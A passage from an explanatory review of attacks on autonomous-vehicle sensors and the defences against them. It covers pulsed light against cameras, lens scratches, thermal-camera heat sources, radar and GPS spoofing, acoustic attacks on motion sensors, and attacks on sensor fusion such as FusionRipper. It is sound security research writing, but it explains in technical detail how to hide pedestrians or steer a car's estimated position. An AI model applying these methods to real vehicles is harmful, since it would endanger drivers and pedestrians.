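Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same depth error without an attacker. The proposed defence therefore uses similarity scores to recognise repeated patterns, whatever their source, and suppress the wrong depth. For neural networks, the defence changes the models themselves, because existing defences proved ineffective. Rejecting an ambiguous match can prevent a confident error but does not by itself reveal the true distance, so the car may still need radar, LiDAR or a view from another angle.

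### Pulsed light and lasers

A single exposure cannot capture both a bright sky and the inside of a tunnel. Many cameras therefore take several exposures in quick succession and merge them, a technique called temporal high dynamic range. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas and long ones in dark areas. One sensor design combines exposures of 43 and 0.043 milliseconds.

Merging several exposures into one image relies on the lighting staying the same throughout. A pulse of light adds energy only to the exposures it overlaps, and longer exposures usually catch more of it. The processor then combines inconsistent exposures, which on some cameras makes the image darker even though the attacker has added light.

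In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) tested pulsed-light attacks on eight camera systems. On a home security camera in a dark room, median brightness dropped from 11.2 with no added light to 9.0 under attack. A steady light of the same measured strength raised it to 68.2, so the timing of the pulses mattered. About 34 percent of the camera's attacked frames were at least 80 percent darker than frames under steady light, and on an iPhone the share was 50 percent. These percentages overstate the darkening relative to an unlit scene, because the steady light brightened the comparison frames.

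Other cameras mostly produced brighter images or local glare. In 27 percent of cases, a single-exposure camera also produced frames at least 50 percent darker than under steady light. Strong pulses can evidently disturb other processing steps too.

In its automotive test, the team used a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source program OpenPilot. The car was parked outdoors with the light 3 metres directly in front of the camera. The area around a traffic cone became at least 50 percent darker in 23 percent of frames, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by as much as 91 percent. A pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter instead. OpenPilot's screen showed neither the green path that marks an open road nor the red path that marks a blocked one, but the researchers did not examine the program's internal decisions or let it drive the car.

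Distance and daylight limit the attack. In simulation, its effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and it changed daytime brightness by less than about 8 percent even at the closest settings. A car at 60 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds, so a brief disturbance at night is more plausible than a long one by day.

The proposed defence checks each exposure before merging and discards one that does not fit. In 756 simulated night scenes it found the corrupted exposure every time, and it rejected nothing in clean scenes. The median brightness error fell from 60 to 13 percent. But the simulation corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and sudden harmless changes in light could also cause a rejection. The prototype added 109 milliseconds per image, which alone exceeds the 100-millisecond limit for immediate control. Its code was not optimised for speed, so a version built into the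 camera's processor could be much faster. Cameras that capture the full brightness range in a single exposure avoid this particular attack.

Lasers can disturb a camera without exploiting the merging step. Vanderbilt University's *Blinded by the Beam* (2026) describes a fixed laser attack that reduces object recognition accuracy by adding bright streaks or coloured circles to the image. Unlike earlier versions, it doesn't need constant adjustment. A lightweight detector on a compact computer identified attacks with more than 90 percent accuracy. At 30 images per second, a 10 percent error rate would mean three wrong results every second, so a car would need to combine results from several images before acting on them.

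### Scratches, stickers and film

An attacker with access to a parked car can alter the camera's lens or its protective cover. Earlier studies used translucent stickers, which leave the same pattern in every image and are fairly easy to find. A study by He and colleagues used small scratches, which look like ordinary wear. A scratch has little effect until a bright, compact light, such as an oncoming headlight or the sun's reflection on a car, shines through it. The scratch then scatters the light into a streak in the image, near the vehicle whose distance the software is trying to estimate.

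The streak interferes with depth estimation from a single camera. One image is not enough to determine distance, so a network estimates it from outlines, shading and the point where an object meets the ground. These cues are easy to disturb, even without touching the camera. *π-Jack*, an earlier attack that changed perspective cues in the scene, increased the mean depth error by more than 14 metres.

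On images from a public driving dataset, the scratches made vehicles appear up to 32 percent closer or 36 percent farther away. At these extremes, a car 30 metres ahead would appear to be about 20 or 41 metres away. Physical tests with acrylic and glass covers also produced errors well above normal variation. To design the scratch, the attacker needs a depth model similar to the vehicle's and approximate knowledge of its camera. The target also has to appear in roughly the expected part of the image. Once made, the scratch can work repeatedly without further action by the attacker.

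He and colleagues argue that the defence must include inspecting the optics. Looking for suspicious objects in the scene would miss this attack, because the scene is unchanged. Even on inspection, the scratch is hard to see without close examination at a favourable angle, and an inspector may dismiss it as wear.

Researchers from Munich presented a "perspective-shift" attack at the VehicleSec 2026 conference, in which the attacker places special tape over a camera or LiDAR (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*). A car's calibration links each pixel or laser direction to a direction in the real world, and tape that bends light would break that link. If it bent the light by one degree, an object 30 metres away would appear about half a metre to the side (a geometric illustration, not a measured result). Laskov stresses that the attacker has to touch the car, which makes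 the attack harder to carry out on many vehicles and means that cleaning and inspection could stop it.

### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record infrared radiation from warm objects, which helps them find pedestrians in darkness and fog. Self-driving companies including Zoox and Nuro have used them. The earliest attacks changed the scene in front of the camera, for example with boards of small bulbs or clothing with hot and cold patches. According to *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks, the bulb boards reduced a detector's precision on pedestrians by 34.5 percent in recorded video.

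Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *The Heat is On*, instead attacked the way the camera forms its image. A thermal sensor distinguishes thousands of intensity levels, which the camera has to compress into 256 shades. It normally uses a method that preserves contrast, but in scenes with widely varying temperatures this can turn into simple linear scaling. Apart from a constant factor, the formula is

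shade = 255 × (I − Imin) / (Imax − Imin)

where I is a pixel's reading and Imin and Imax are the lowest and highest readings in the image. Suppose a scene runs from 6,500 to 7,500 and a pedestrian reads 7,300. The pedestrian gets a shade of 204. If a hot lamp raises the maximum to 16,000, the same pedestrian drops to 21 and almost disappears. The lamp can be anywhere in view because the scaling applies to the entire image.

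With the lamp 5 metres from the camera, all three detectors missed every pedestrian at 5 to 12 metres in images from two of three cameras, by day and at night. The researchers had set one of these two cameras to produce linear scaling. In a public driving dataset, 19 to 32 percent of images naturally met the condition for linear scaling, depending on the setting. The result therefore shows how severe the failure can be, but not how often an attacker would find a suitable scene.

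One defence ignores sharp spikes in the distribution of readings before it adjusts the contrast. With this defence, one detector found a stationary pedestrian in 96 to 100 percent of images at distances of 5 to 20 metres. A broad warm surface may not create such a spike, so it could be harder to filter out.

Another weakness lies in calibration. Thermal sensors drift, so the camera regularly estimates a correction for each pixel by averaging recent images:

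new average = w × new reading + (1 − w) × old average

For one camera, w was about 0.2, so a steady heat source accounts for 89 percent of the average after ten updates. If the source then leaves the view, the camera keeps subtracting heat that is no longer there. A detector can misclassify the resulting dark shape as a pedestrian until the next calibration, often minutes later. The camera first has to face the source at close range for some time, for example while the car waits at a traffic light. In the outdoor tests, the source was 0.5 metres from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the third.

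The researchers tested both failures with the cameras on a car travelling at 40 km/h. The ranges in the table cover the three detectors.

| Thermal camera | Real pedestrian missed | False pedestrian detected after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | at least 55% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | at least 92% |
| FPV XK-C130 | 43–78% | at least 84% |

One defense against the false shapes pauses the correction for any pixel whose average keeps rising for too long. This removed the shape in a test with one camera and a continuous heat source, but the test did not cover intermittent heat. With the change in place, a pedestrian who stood in view for five minutes was still detectable with 92 percent confidence.

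Reflections inside a thermal camera's lens can also create a false object on the opposite side of the image from the heat source. Ordinary cameras produce similar flares, but a thermal camera's circular opening preserves the source's shape. When the camera was stationary and 1 to 2 metres from the source, detectors reported a pedestrian in 61 to 100 percent of images. When the camera moved at 2.5 km/h, the rate fell to between 24 and 76 percent, depending on the detector. A defence that dims the area opposite any very hot spot removed every false object in tests, but it might also dim a real person standing there.

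Adding an ordinary camera did not reliably correct these errors. In tests on recorded images, Bhupathiraju and colleagues altered only the thermal images. Two models that combine thermal and visible-light images still reported false pedestrians in up to 91 and 98 percent of images with lens reflections. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* notes that driving systems often give thermal detections more weight when visible contrast drops sharply. An attack on the thermal camera at night or in fog would therefore come when the car depends on that camera most.

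## How can radar, satellite positioning and motion sensors be deceived?

Radar and satellite positioning calculate distances from radio signals, which an attacker can imitate. Sound and radio waves can disturb the moving parts and circuits of motion sensors, even though these sensors do not rely on outside signals.

### How radar measures distance and speed

Most automotive radars transmit chirps, short signals whose frequency rises at a steady rate. By the time an echo returns, the radar is already transmitting at a higher frequency. The difference between the two frequencies gives the distance:

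distance = speed of light × frequency difference / (2 × slope)

A chirp's slope is the rate at which its frequency rises. In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2023) simulated a long-range radar with a slope of about 48 megahertz per microsecond. An echo from a car 30 metres away takes 0.2 microseconds to return, so its frequency is about 9.6 megahertz lower than that of the signal the radar is then sending.

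To measure speed, the radar compares the echo's phase (its position within the wave cycle) from one chirp to the next:

speed = wavelength × phase change / (4π × time between chirps)

At 77 gigahertz, the wavelength is 3.9 millimetres. A car approaching at 10 metres per second moves 0.2 millimetres between chirps 21 microseconds apart, which changes the echo's phase by about 39 degrees. The radar combines a series of chirps, often 256, into one frame. It then reports an object wherever the signal exceeds a threshold, which it usually sets from the noise at neighbouring distances and speeds.

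### Adding, hiding and moving objects

To create a phantom, an attacker times the false signal as in a LiDAR injection, but also has to copy whole chirps. A timing error of 20 nanoseconds moves the phantom by 3 metres. If the copied chirp has the wrong slope, the frequency difference changes during the chirp and the phantom blurs. The phase also has to change between chirps to match the phantom's apparent motion, since tracking software may reject an object that seems to approach but never gets closer. *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov and Wool, 2021) describes an attack in which a single rogue radar falsified distance and speed together, so that the phantom moved as a real vehicle could.

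An attacker can hide an object by raising the radar's detection threshold above the strength of the object's echo. To do this, the attacker sends chirps with a slightly different slope, which spread energy around the object's real distance and speed. In Hunt and colleagues' simulations, with the attacker 75 metres away, detection dropped sharply for objects more than about 25 metres from the radar. Closer objects returned echoes stronger than the attacker's signal. Braking from 60 km/h takes 20 metres, so an object that first appears at 25 metres leaves about 0.3 seconds to react. To make an object appear somewhere else, the attacker hides the real one and adds a phantom at the new position.

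To make a phantom appear closer than the attacker, the attacker must send a signal before the radar's own chirp arrives, which requires predicting the waveform. Most earlier attacks assumed that the attacker already knew the waveform, but *MadRadar*, a black-box attack, estimates its slope and timing by listening to a few frames. Ninety percent of its phantoms stayed within the error shown in the table. The simulated figures cover only successful attacks, which made up more than 90 percent of attacked frames.

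| Test | Radar frequency | Distance error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated long-range radar | 77 GHz | 1.28 m | 0.04 m/s |
| Simulated short-range radar | 77 GHz | 1.09 m | 0.12 m/s |
| Physical prototype | 1.5 GHz | 9.67 m | 1.80 m/s |

The prototype was less precise because its affordable radio hardware could not reach automotive frequencies. It still hid a real car from a stationary radar at 50 metres. In another test, it made a car driving away at about 9 metres per second appear to turn round and approach. The attack also worked between two moving vehicles, although the target was again a 1.5-gigahertz research radar. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reports wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars at 76 to 78 gigahertz that created moving phantom objects and hid real ones, so the higher frequency does not in itself prevent spoofing.

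Hunt and colleagues' phantoms appear in the attacker's direction. *Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Zhou and Yan, 2025) presents an attack that places phantoms at chosen angles. Its average errors, measured only in simulation, were 0.45 metres in distance and 2.67 degrees in direction. At 50 metres, that angular error shifts a phantom 2.3 metres sideways, enough to put it in the wrong lane.

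### Reflecting the radar's own signal

An attacker can avoid the timing problem by altering the radar's own signal and sending it back. For *mmSpoof* (2023), Vennam, Jain and colleagues built a device that receives each chirp, shifts its frequency and returns it. The shift changes the distance the radar measures. Raising the frequency makes the device seem closer and lowering it makes the device seem farther away, whereas a simple delay could only make it seem farther away.

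The same shift also changes the object's apparent speed. On the radar in the earlier example, a shift of 3.2 megahertz moves an object by 10 metres. That shift would also correspond to a speed far beyond what the radar can measure, so the speed reading wraps around to a value within its range. The attacker corrects that value by adjusting the shift slightly, because a change of about 5 kilohertz alters the speed by 10 metres per second but moves the object by less than 2 centimetres.

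The attack worked at up to 100 metres against a commercial 24-gigahertz radar mounted on a vehicle. It needs no synchronisation, and if the radar pauses to check for false signals, the reflections pause too. Plain jamming is easier for a car to recognise because strong noise stops the radar from working normally.

Some attacks deceive sensors without transmitting a signal. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes objects with reflective or absorbent surfaces that alter what the radar detects. *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes* (2026) describes deceiving wireless sensors with metasurfaces, which are engineered to control how they reflect waves. According to Hunt and colleagues, the passive patches available in 2023 had to be tailored to a particular radar and setting, and the attacker could not move the phantom object during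 the attack.

### Randomised radar waveforms

Radars can vary their chirps unpredictably, much as newer LiDARs vary their pulse timing. *BlueFMCW* (2020) proposed random frequency hopping as a defence against both interference and spoofing. Hunt and colleagues randomly varied the start time of each frame, with a standard deviation of 1 microsecond. A prediction error of that size moves a phantom by 150 metres, so the phantom attack failed. But when the attacker spread interference over about 1,000 metres of range, the radar still failed to detect the real car, because this attack, like flooding against LiDAR, did not depend on precise timing.

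Hopping also competes with image detail. The smallest separation at which a radar can distinguish two objects is

separation = speed of light / (2 × chirp bandwidth)

A radar chirp that covers 150 megahertz can separate objects 1 metre apart, and one that covers 1.5 gigahertz can separate objects 10 centimetres apart. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (2026) shows that changing frequency from chirp to chirp has no benefit when a single chirp fills the whole available band. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (2026) models radars that start each chirp at a random time. Both studies concern accidental interference, and neither measures resistance to an attacker who listens and adapts.

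Reflection attacks require a different check, because the reflected signal keeps any random timing. The radar can alternate the slope of its chirps, so that the same frequency shift produces two inconsistent distances. In *Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, Qian and Pathak (2025) point out that this halves the range of speeds the radar can measure. An attacker might also estimate each chirp's slope in real time.

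One detection method keeps the radar's chirps identical and checks how the frequency shift varies within each one. The shift caused by real motion grows in proportion to the radar's frequency, so it is about 5 percent larger at 81 gigahertz than at 77, while the shift from an attacker's device stays constant. The radar therefore splits each chirp into a lower-frequency and a higher-frequency half and compares the speeds measured from each. To check distance, it spaces some chirps unevenly, which removes the wrapped-around speed reading that a large artificial shift depends on. In indoor and outdoor tests with a 77-gigahertz radar, the method detected almost all altered reflections. It would probably miss a passive patch that reflects the signal without shifting its frequency.

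*AttackDeceiver* uses a special radar waveform to obtain two independent estimates of distance and speed. The waveform also causes an adaptive attacker's device to produce false objects whose speed jumps unrealistically. A prototype made from commercial radar kits identified more than 97.9 percent of false objects and raised the ratio of signal to noise and interference by more than 13.46 decibels, a factor of about 22.

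### Taking over a satellite receiver

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. For each satellite,

measured distance = true distance + speed of light × receiver clock error

Delaying one satellite's signal by 100 nanoseconds adds 30 metres to the receiver's measured distance from that satellite. Delaying every signal equally would only change the receiver's estimate of its clock error, so an attacker who wants to choose the false position has to adjust each signal separately.

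Satellite signals are weak when they reach the ground. Jamming overwhelms them with noise, so the receiver loses position and time, as Gettysburg Connection's *From Hormuz to the cockpit* explains. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver keeps reporting a position. If an attacker simply transmits stronger signals for another location, the reported position jumps. Software can easily reject the jump, because a car at 60 km/h cannot move 50 metres in a tenth of a second.

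An attacker can avoid a sudden jump in the reported position by taking over the receiver gradually. The attacker first sends counterfeit signals that match the real ones in frequency, phase and timing, so the position stays correct. The attacker then increases the power of the counterfeit signals until the receiver locks on to them, and slowly shifts their timing. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) reports that repeated small steps in the same direction are much harder to detect than other spoofing. A false sideways drift of 0.1 metres per second covers the 0.29 metres between a car and its lane line in about 3 seconds.

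Precise control of a spoofed satellite position is difficult in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that noise and incomplete knowledge of the receiver often limit accuracy to metres. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), the attacker often also needs to know the car's location, route and destination. With that knowledge, the attacker can design a false path that fits the car's real movements and the road network.

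Satellite spoofing can also affect LiDAR. A car moves during each scan, and some systems use satellite data to correct the resulting distortion. False satellite data can therefore distort the point cloud and cause object detection errors. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the published version of this attack is practical, because the attacker would need access to the car's LiDAR data.

### Interference that reached road vehicles

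Interference with satellite signals has disrupted road transport in northern Poland. gov.pl's *When GPS lies* (2026) describes the interference as deliberate and links it to the conflict between Russia and Western countries that support Ukraine. False time signals disrupted tachographs, which record truck drivers' working hours, and some trucks could not continue. Rental scooters can slow down or brake abruptly when their systems place them in a restricted zone. In 2025, car-sharing apps showed cars from the Gdańsk area in the middle of a bay or in Russia, and customers could not unlock them or end their rentals.

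Norwegian officials say GPS disruption can also cause problems for police cars and ambulances, according to Undark (2025). In *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, Todd Humphreys of the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab suggested that Persian Gulf states may be accepting disruption to their own delivery drivers to divert attack drones.

None of these reports describes an attack aimed at a self-driving car, but they show that cars can encounter false satellite signals without being the target, and that services around the car may fail even when it can still steer. Spoofing equipment is also available outside the military. Undark describes how Pokémon GO players who faked their locations helped make spoofing accessible to non-experts.

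### Detecting and authenticating satellite signals

To detect false satellite signals, a car can compare the distance it has travelled according to satellite positioning with the distance measured by its own sensors. At 60 km/h, a false drift of 0.1 metres per second along the road changes the apparent speed by only 0.6 percent, which ordinary measurement error could hide. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) therefore tracks how the mismatch develops over time. In one dataset, the method detected both attacks within four sampling steps of their start, but two attacks are too few to establish a detection rate.

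*Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* describes a check that compares the manoeuvres implied by satellite data with those shown by the camera. If the satellite data imply a left turn while the camera shows the car going straight, the position is suspect. A false path that copies the car's turns would pass this check unless landmarks or roadside data reveal the difference.

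Carrier-phase tests are more sensitive. Receivers can measure the phase of the main civilian GPS signal, which has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres, precisely enough to detect movements of less than a centimetre. Bumps in the road move the antenna in ways that an attacker cannot predict, so counterfeit signals do not match the readings from the car's motion sensors. In 2022, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reported a test of this kind that detected spoofing within two seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 33 metres. Other phase-based methods require synchronised measurements and special antennas, which self-driving vehicles do not always have.

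Authentication lets a receiver check that a signal's contents came from a real satellite. Europe's Galileo system has provided authenticated navigation messages to civilian users since July 2025. An attacker can't invent these messages but can still record a genuine signal and rebroadcast it late. The message then passes the check, but the receiver calculates the wrong position because it relies on the signal's arrival time. Chimera, a scheme for civilian GPS signals cited in *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information* (2025), also authenticates the rapid code that receivers use to measure arrival time. This makes forgery harder, but detecting a replay of the complete signal still requires separate timing checks.

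In *Cyber-Attacks against AI Stack in Autonomous Driving & Intelligent Transportation*, Chen warned in 2022 that attackers could use known methods to evade every existing detection technique. His evidence was a 2016 review, which does not cover newer detection techniques.

### Sound and radio waves against motion sensors

A typical accelerometer contains a tiny mass on springs and measures how far the mass moves when the car speeds up or brakes. A gyroscope uses a vibrating structure to measure rotation. Sound at a sensor's natural frequency makes these parts swing much further than sound at other frequencies. At resonance, the movement is approximately

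movement = Q × force / spring stiffness

where Q measures how little the structure damps its own vibration. With a Q of 100, a weak sound moves the mass as far as a steady force 100 times stronger.

The vibration is too fast to resemble driving, but digital sampling can make it look slower. If a sensor takes 1,000 readings per second, a 5,001-hertz vibration appears as a 1-hertz movement unless a filter removes it first. Electromagnetic interference can enter through the wiring, as it does in a LiDAR, and produce false readings without moving the mass.

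Even small errors accumulate. If a car at 60 km/h relied on its gyroscope alone, a false rotation of 1 degree per second would shift its estimated position 1.3 metres sideways after 3 seconds. Other sensors would normally correct this, so the attack is most effective when satellite and LiDAR positions are also unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues consider these attacks hard to carry out on the road because the source must be close to the sensor and precisely aligned with it. Sound pressure from a small source is inversely proportional to distance, so at 10 metres it is one hundredth of what it is at 10 centimetres. The car's body and the sensor's mounting absorb more of the sound, and traffic adds noise. Shielding and grounding also weaken radio interference. Researchers have used powerful pulsed lasers to create vibrations in gyroscopes, but only in the laboratory.

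Acoustic attacks can also affect cameras that use motion sensors to stabilise the image. False motion readings make the stabiliser blur a steady picture. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that combines this blur with a printed patch. The patch alone does not affect the detector, so the attacker can use sound to control when it takes effect.

Manufacturers can isolate motion sensors from vibration or filter out readings that do not fit a model of how the vehicle moves. Some drone controllers carry several motion sensors with different natural frequencies, so that one tone is unlikely to disturb them all equally. A car can also compare its motion sensors with its wheel speed, since sound that shakes an accelerometer does not change how fast the wheels turn.

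## Does combining several sensors stop these attacks?

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the car's position or surroundings. It can protect the car when an attacker feeds false data to only one sensor, because data from the others can outweigh or contradict it. How well this works depends on the rule the software uses to combine the data.

### Weighting by certainty

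Positioning software usually gives more weight to more precise sources. Suppose a satellite receiver reports position x₁ with a typical error σ₁, and LiDAR scan matching reports x₂ with a typical error σ₂. If the two errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average is

position = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

With a satellite error of 1 metre and a LiDAR error of 0.1 metres, the LiDAR reading has 100 times the weight of the satellite reading. An attacker who shifts the satellite reading by 5 metres moves the estimate by only about 5 centimetres. On a featureless road, the LiDAR error might grow to 2 metres, which would give the satellite reading four-fifths of the weight. The same false reading would then move the estimate by 4 metres.

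Many driving systems apply this principle through a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position from motion sensors and corrects it with each new measurement. In one dimension,

new position = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R)

where P is the squared uncertainty of the prediction and R that of the measurement. The filter usually also discards outliers. A common test rejects a measurement if

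(measurement − prediction)² / (P + R) > 3.84

When the prediction is accurate to 0.1 metres, this test rejects the 5-metre satellite error. The largest error that passes, about 2 metres, moves the estimate by 2 centimetres. When the prediction is accurate only to 2 metres, an error of 4.4 metres passes and moves the estimate by 3.5 metres. A less certain prediction therefore helps the attacker by both loosening the test and giving the false reading more weight.

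The position error can also persist after the LiDAR recovers. Once the filter accepts the false reading, it calculates a smaller uncertainty for its new, wrong position. If the LiDAR then reports the true position to within 10 centimetres, the outlier test rejects that reading.

### Waiting for a weak moment

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) called this the take-over effect in *Drift with Devil* and designed an attack, FusionRipper, to exploit it. They mainly targeted the positioning software of Baidu's Apollo driving system, which normally had an error of about 5 centimetres. The success rates are now out of date because they describe software published in 2018, but the same weakness can affect any Kalman filter that weights its sources this way.

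In FusionRipper, an attacker in a following vehicle cannot observe the filter's uncertainty, so they infer it from how the car moves. The attacker first shifts the car's satellite-reported position sideways by a small, constant amount. If the software wrongly calculates that the car has drifted right, it steers left. While the other position sources outweigh the false one, the car barely moves sideways. Once it strays about 0.3 metres from the lane centre, the attacker increases the false offset exponentially.

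The researchers tested the attack on six recordings of real drives. They counted it as successful if it caused a position error large enough to take the car off the road (0.9 metres on local roads) or into the oncoming lane (2.4 metres). Within two minutes, the attack reached the off-road error from at least 97 percent of starting points in every recording and the oncoming-lane error from at least 91 percent. On one recording, a constant offset alone reached the off-road error only 14 percent of the time, and immediate escalation did so 10 percent of the time.

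The team calculated these rates after finding the best attack settings for each recording. When they chose settings using other recordings, average success was 84 percent for leaving the road and 81 percent for entering the oncoming lane. The attacker also had to control the false position to within about 6 centimetres. Tripling that error reduced success on one recording to 84 and 74 percent. The review by Zhang and colleagues reports that real satellite spoofing is often accurate only to metres. The team also did not attack a real car, so the study is stronger evidence that the filter is flawed than that the attack is practical on the road.

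In a follow-up, *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) added a source that the filter did not use. Their software uses a camera to measure the car's position between the painted lane lines and compares it with the fused position. On recorded drives, it detected every FusionRipper attack before the car would have touched a lane line, with no false alarms. In a physical test, a car-sized experimental vehicle drove out of its lane without the defence but stopped within it when the defence was on.

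Junctions often lack lane markings, but the attacker cannot choose where the filter will become uncertain. Of 1,813 attack starting points, only 15 led to success on a stretch without markings. The researchers did not consider an attacker who deceives the positioning system and the lane camera at once.

### One object that fools both sensors

Some object detection systems merge camera and LiDAR data within one neural network, while others run a separate detector on each sensor's data and match the results. Either approach can fail if a single object produces misleading data in both sensors.

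A printed pattern changes the camera image but has little effect on the distances a LiDAR measures. An object's shape affects both, because it changes the outline and shading in the image and the positions of the LiDAR points. An attacker can therefore optimise a shape in the same way as an adversarial patch, except that each simulated view needs an image and a matching point cloud.

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study of such physical attacks, *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues). Comparing the sensors' readings does not expose the attacker's object, because both sensors measure it correctly and the networks then misinterpret the measurements. The attacker has to place the object on the road and needs a model of the detector, or at least access to its outputs,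 but doesn't need to synchronise with the LiDAR or aim at it. A shape optimised for a 2021 network may not work on a current one.

### False points in a real object's line of sight

A camera measures direction much better than distance. A point at sideways position X, height Y and distance Z appears in the image at

(f × X / Z, f × Y / Z)

where f is the focal length. Doubling X, Y and Z leaves the result unchanged, so all points along one line of sight share a pixel. The box that a detector draws around a car in the image therefore corresponds to a widening region of space called a frustum.

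In a frustum attack, the attacker adds false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real object, within its frustum, the region of space that projects onto the object's bounding box in the camera image. The camera's two-dimensional detection of the real object then seems to confirm the false one. On an empty road, the camera image would show no object to match the false points.

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reports that a few tens of false LiDAR points were enough to compromise three LiDAR-only designs and five camera-LiDAR fusion models. The attacker did not need to know how the perception software worked. However, the attack requires a real object in a suitable direction and precise placement of the false points. Random pulse timing in newer LiDARs makes that placement much harder for an attacker with a laser.

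### Tampering inside a sensor

Malicious code inside the LiDAR avoids this obstacle because it can change the measurements after the LiDAR makes them. *What Would Trojans Do?* (Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) considers code or altered hardware that enters through a supplier, a software update or a remote connection.

The attacker's code can read the LiDAR's outgoing data but has no access to the camera images or the driving software, and it does not initially know where the LiDAR is mounted. The data format fixes each measurement's direction, so the code mainly changes distances. Removing too many points or disrupting the timing would trigger basic integrity checks.

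The code can calculate some of the missing information. If a beam points downward at angle φ and measures distance ρ to the ground, the LiDAR's height is

h = ρ × sin φ

A distance of 7 metres at 15 degrees gives a height of 1.8 metres. The team used a small neural network to find objects, but its true positive rate was only 57 percent. The code still selected a real object 95 percent of the time by following detections over several scans and waiting for a clear target. Even a small network may need more computing power than is available inside a LiDAR.

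The tested attacks added fake objects, removed real ones, shifted objects along the line of sight or replayed old scans. In simulation, researchers attacked a version of Apollo that combines camera and LiDAR data. A fake object caused emergency braking, and scans replayed in reverse order led to a collision with a stopped car.

### How much fusion helps

The same study tested each attack against four designs, and the results are evidence for fusion. The table shows the share of recorded scenes in which an attack made the software detect a danger that did not exist. The ranges cover two public datasets with 171 scenes in total.

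| Attack on LiDAR data | LiDAR alone | Ordinary camera-LiDAR fusion | Fusion with disagreement monitor | Separate 3D tracks, then fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented object | 97–100% | 36–56% | 22–25% | 2–3% |
| Object shifted along line of sight | 65–67% | 57–60% | 35–41% | 0–1% |
| Scans replayed forwards | 31–33% | 31–44% | 17–28% | 2–8% |
| Scans replayed in reverse | 32–36% | 23–44% | 14–17% | 2–14% |

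Ordinary fusion cut the success rate of attacks that invent an object by about half or more, but barely reduced the success rate of attacks that shift an object within its frustum. It gave no consistent protection against replayed scans, because on a fairly straight road an object's old positions often overlap with its current position in the camera image.

The disagreement monitor corrects a weakness in how tracking software confirms objects. A tracker typically raises an object's score when a sensor detects it and adds ln(1 − D), a negative number, when a sensor misses it, where D is the expected detection rate. If D is 90 percent, each camera miss lowers the score by 2.3 points. If a convincing false LiDAR detection adds 3 points, the combined score still rises by 0.7 points per frame, and the tracker eventually accepts the object. The monitor keeps a separate score for each sensor, so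 the gap between the LiDAR and camera scores grows by 5.3 points per frame.

The last design instead estimates each object's distance from the camera image and tracks objects in three dimensions separately for the camera and the LiDAR. It can therefore detect when the two sensors place an object in the same direction but at different distances. This almost eliminated false dangers from frustum attacks, but the design missed more objects even without an attack.

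Requiring agreement also makes it easier to hide an object. When the attacker removed objects from the LiDAR data in one dataset, missed objects rose by 0.49 per frame with LiDAR alone, 0.06 with ordinary fusion, and 0.42 and 0.43 with the two more cautious designs. These designs reject an object if only one sensor supports it, even when that sensor is correct. With just two sensors, a simple rule cannot prevent both invented and hidden objects, because one compromised sensor can invent an object if either sensor's report is enough and hide one if both must report it.

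Fusion was more effective against errors in camera detections than in LiDAR detections. When Hallyburton and colleagues shifted the camera detections by random errors with a standard deviation of 100 pixels, one fusion tracker performed almost as well as before. Errors of half a metre in the LiDAR detections degraded its performance significantly. The tracker was robust to camera errors because it depended mainly on LiDAR, so cars without LiDAR would not have this protection. LiDAR distances also cannot correct a misread speed limit or traffic light.

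The clearest evidence for fusion comes from satellite spoofing. Shen and colleagues searched exhaustively for the most effective false satellite readings, but in 76 percent of the 10-second windows in a real recording, none produced an error large enough to take the car off a local road. With noise-free simulated data, the largest error was 8 centimetres. Random false positions succeeded in less than 4 percent of attempts, compared with 98 percent for FusionRipper on the same recording. Fusion therefore stopped most crude attacks on the satellite receiver, and attackers needed to exploit the filter's weak moments to succeed reliably.

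### Breaking the time alignment

Comparing a camera image with a LiDAR scan makes sense only if both show the same moment. Cameras typically take 30 to 60 images per second and LiDARs 10 to 20 scans, so software pairs them by timestamp:

|camera timestamp − LiDAR timestamp| ≤ tolerance

DejaVu, the attack by Shahriar and colleagues, makes the software pair data from different moments. It leaves every image and point cloud intact, so a check of each sensor's content finds nothing wrong.

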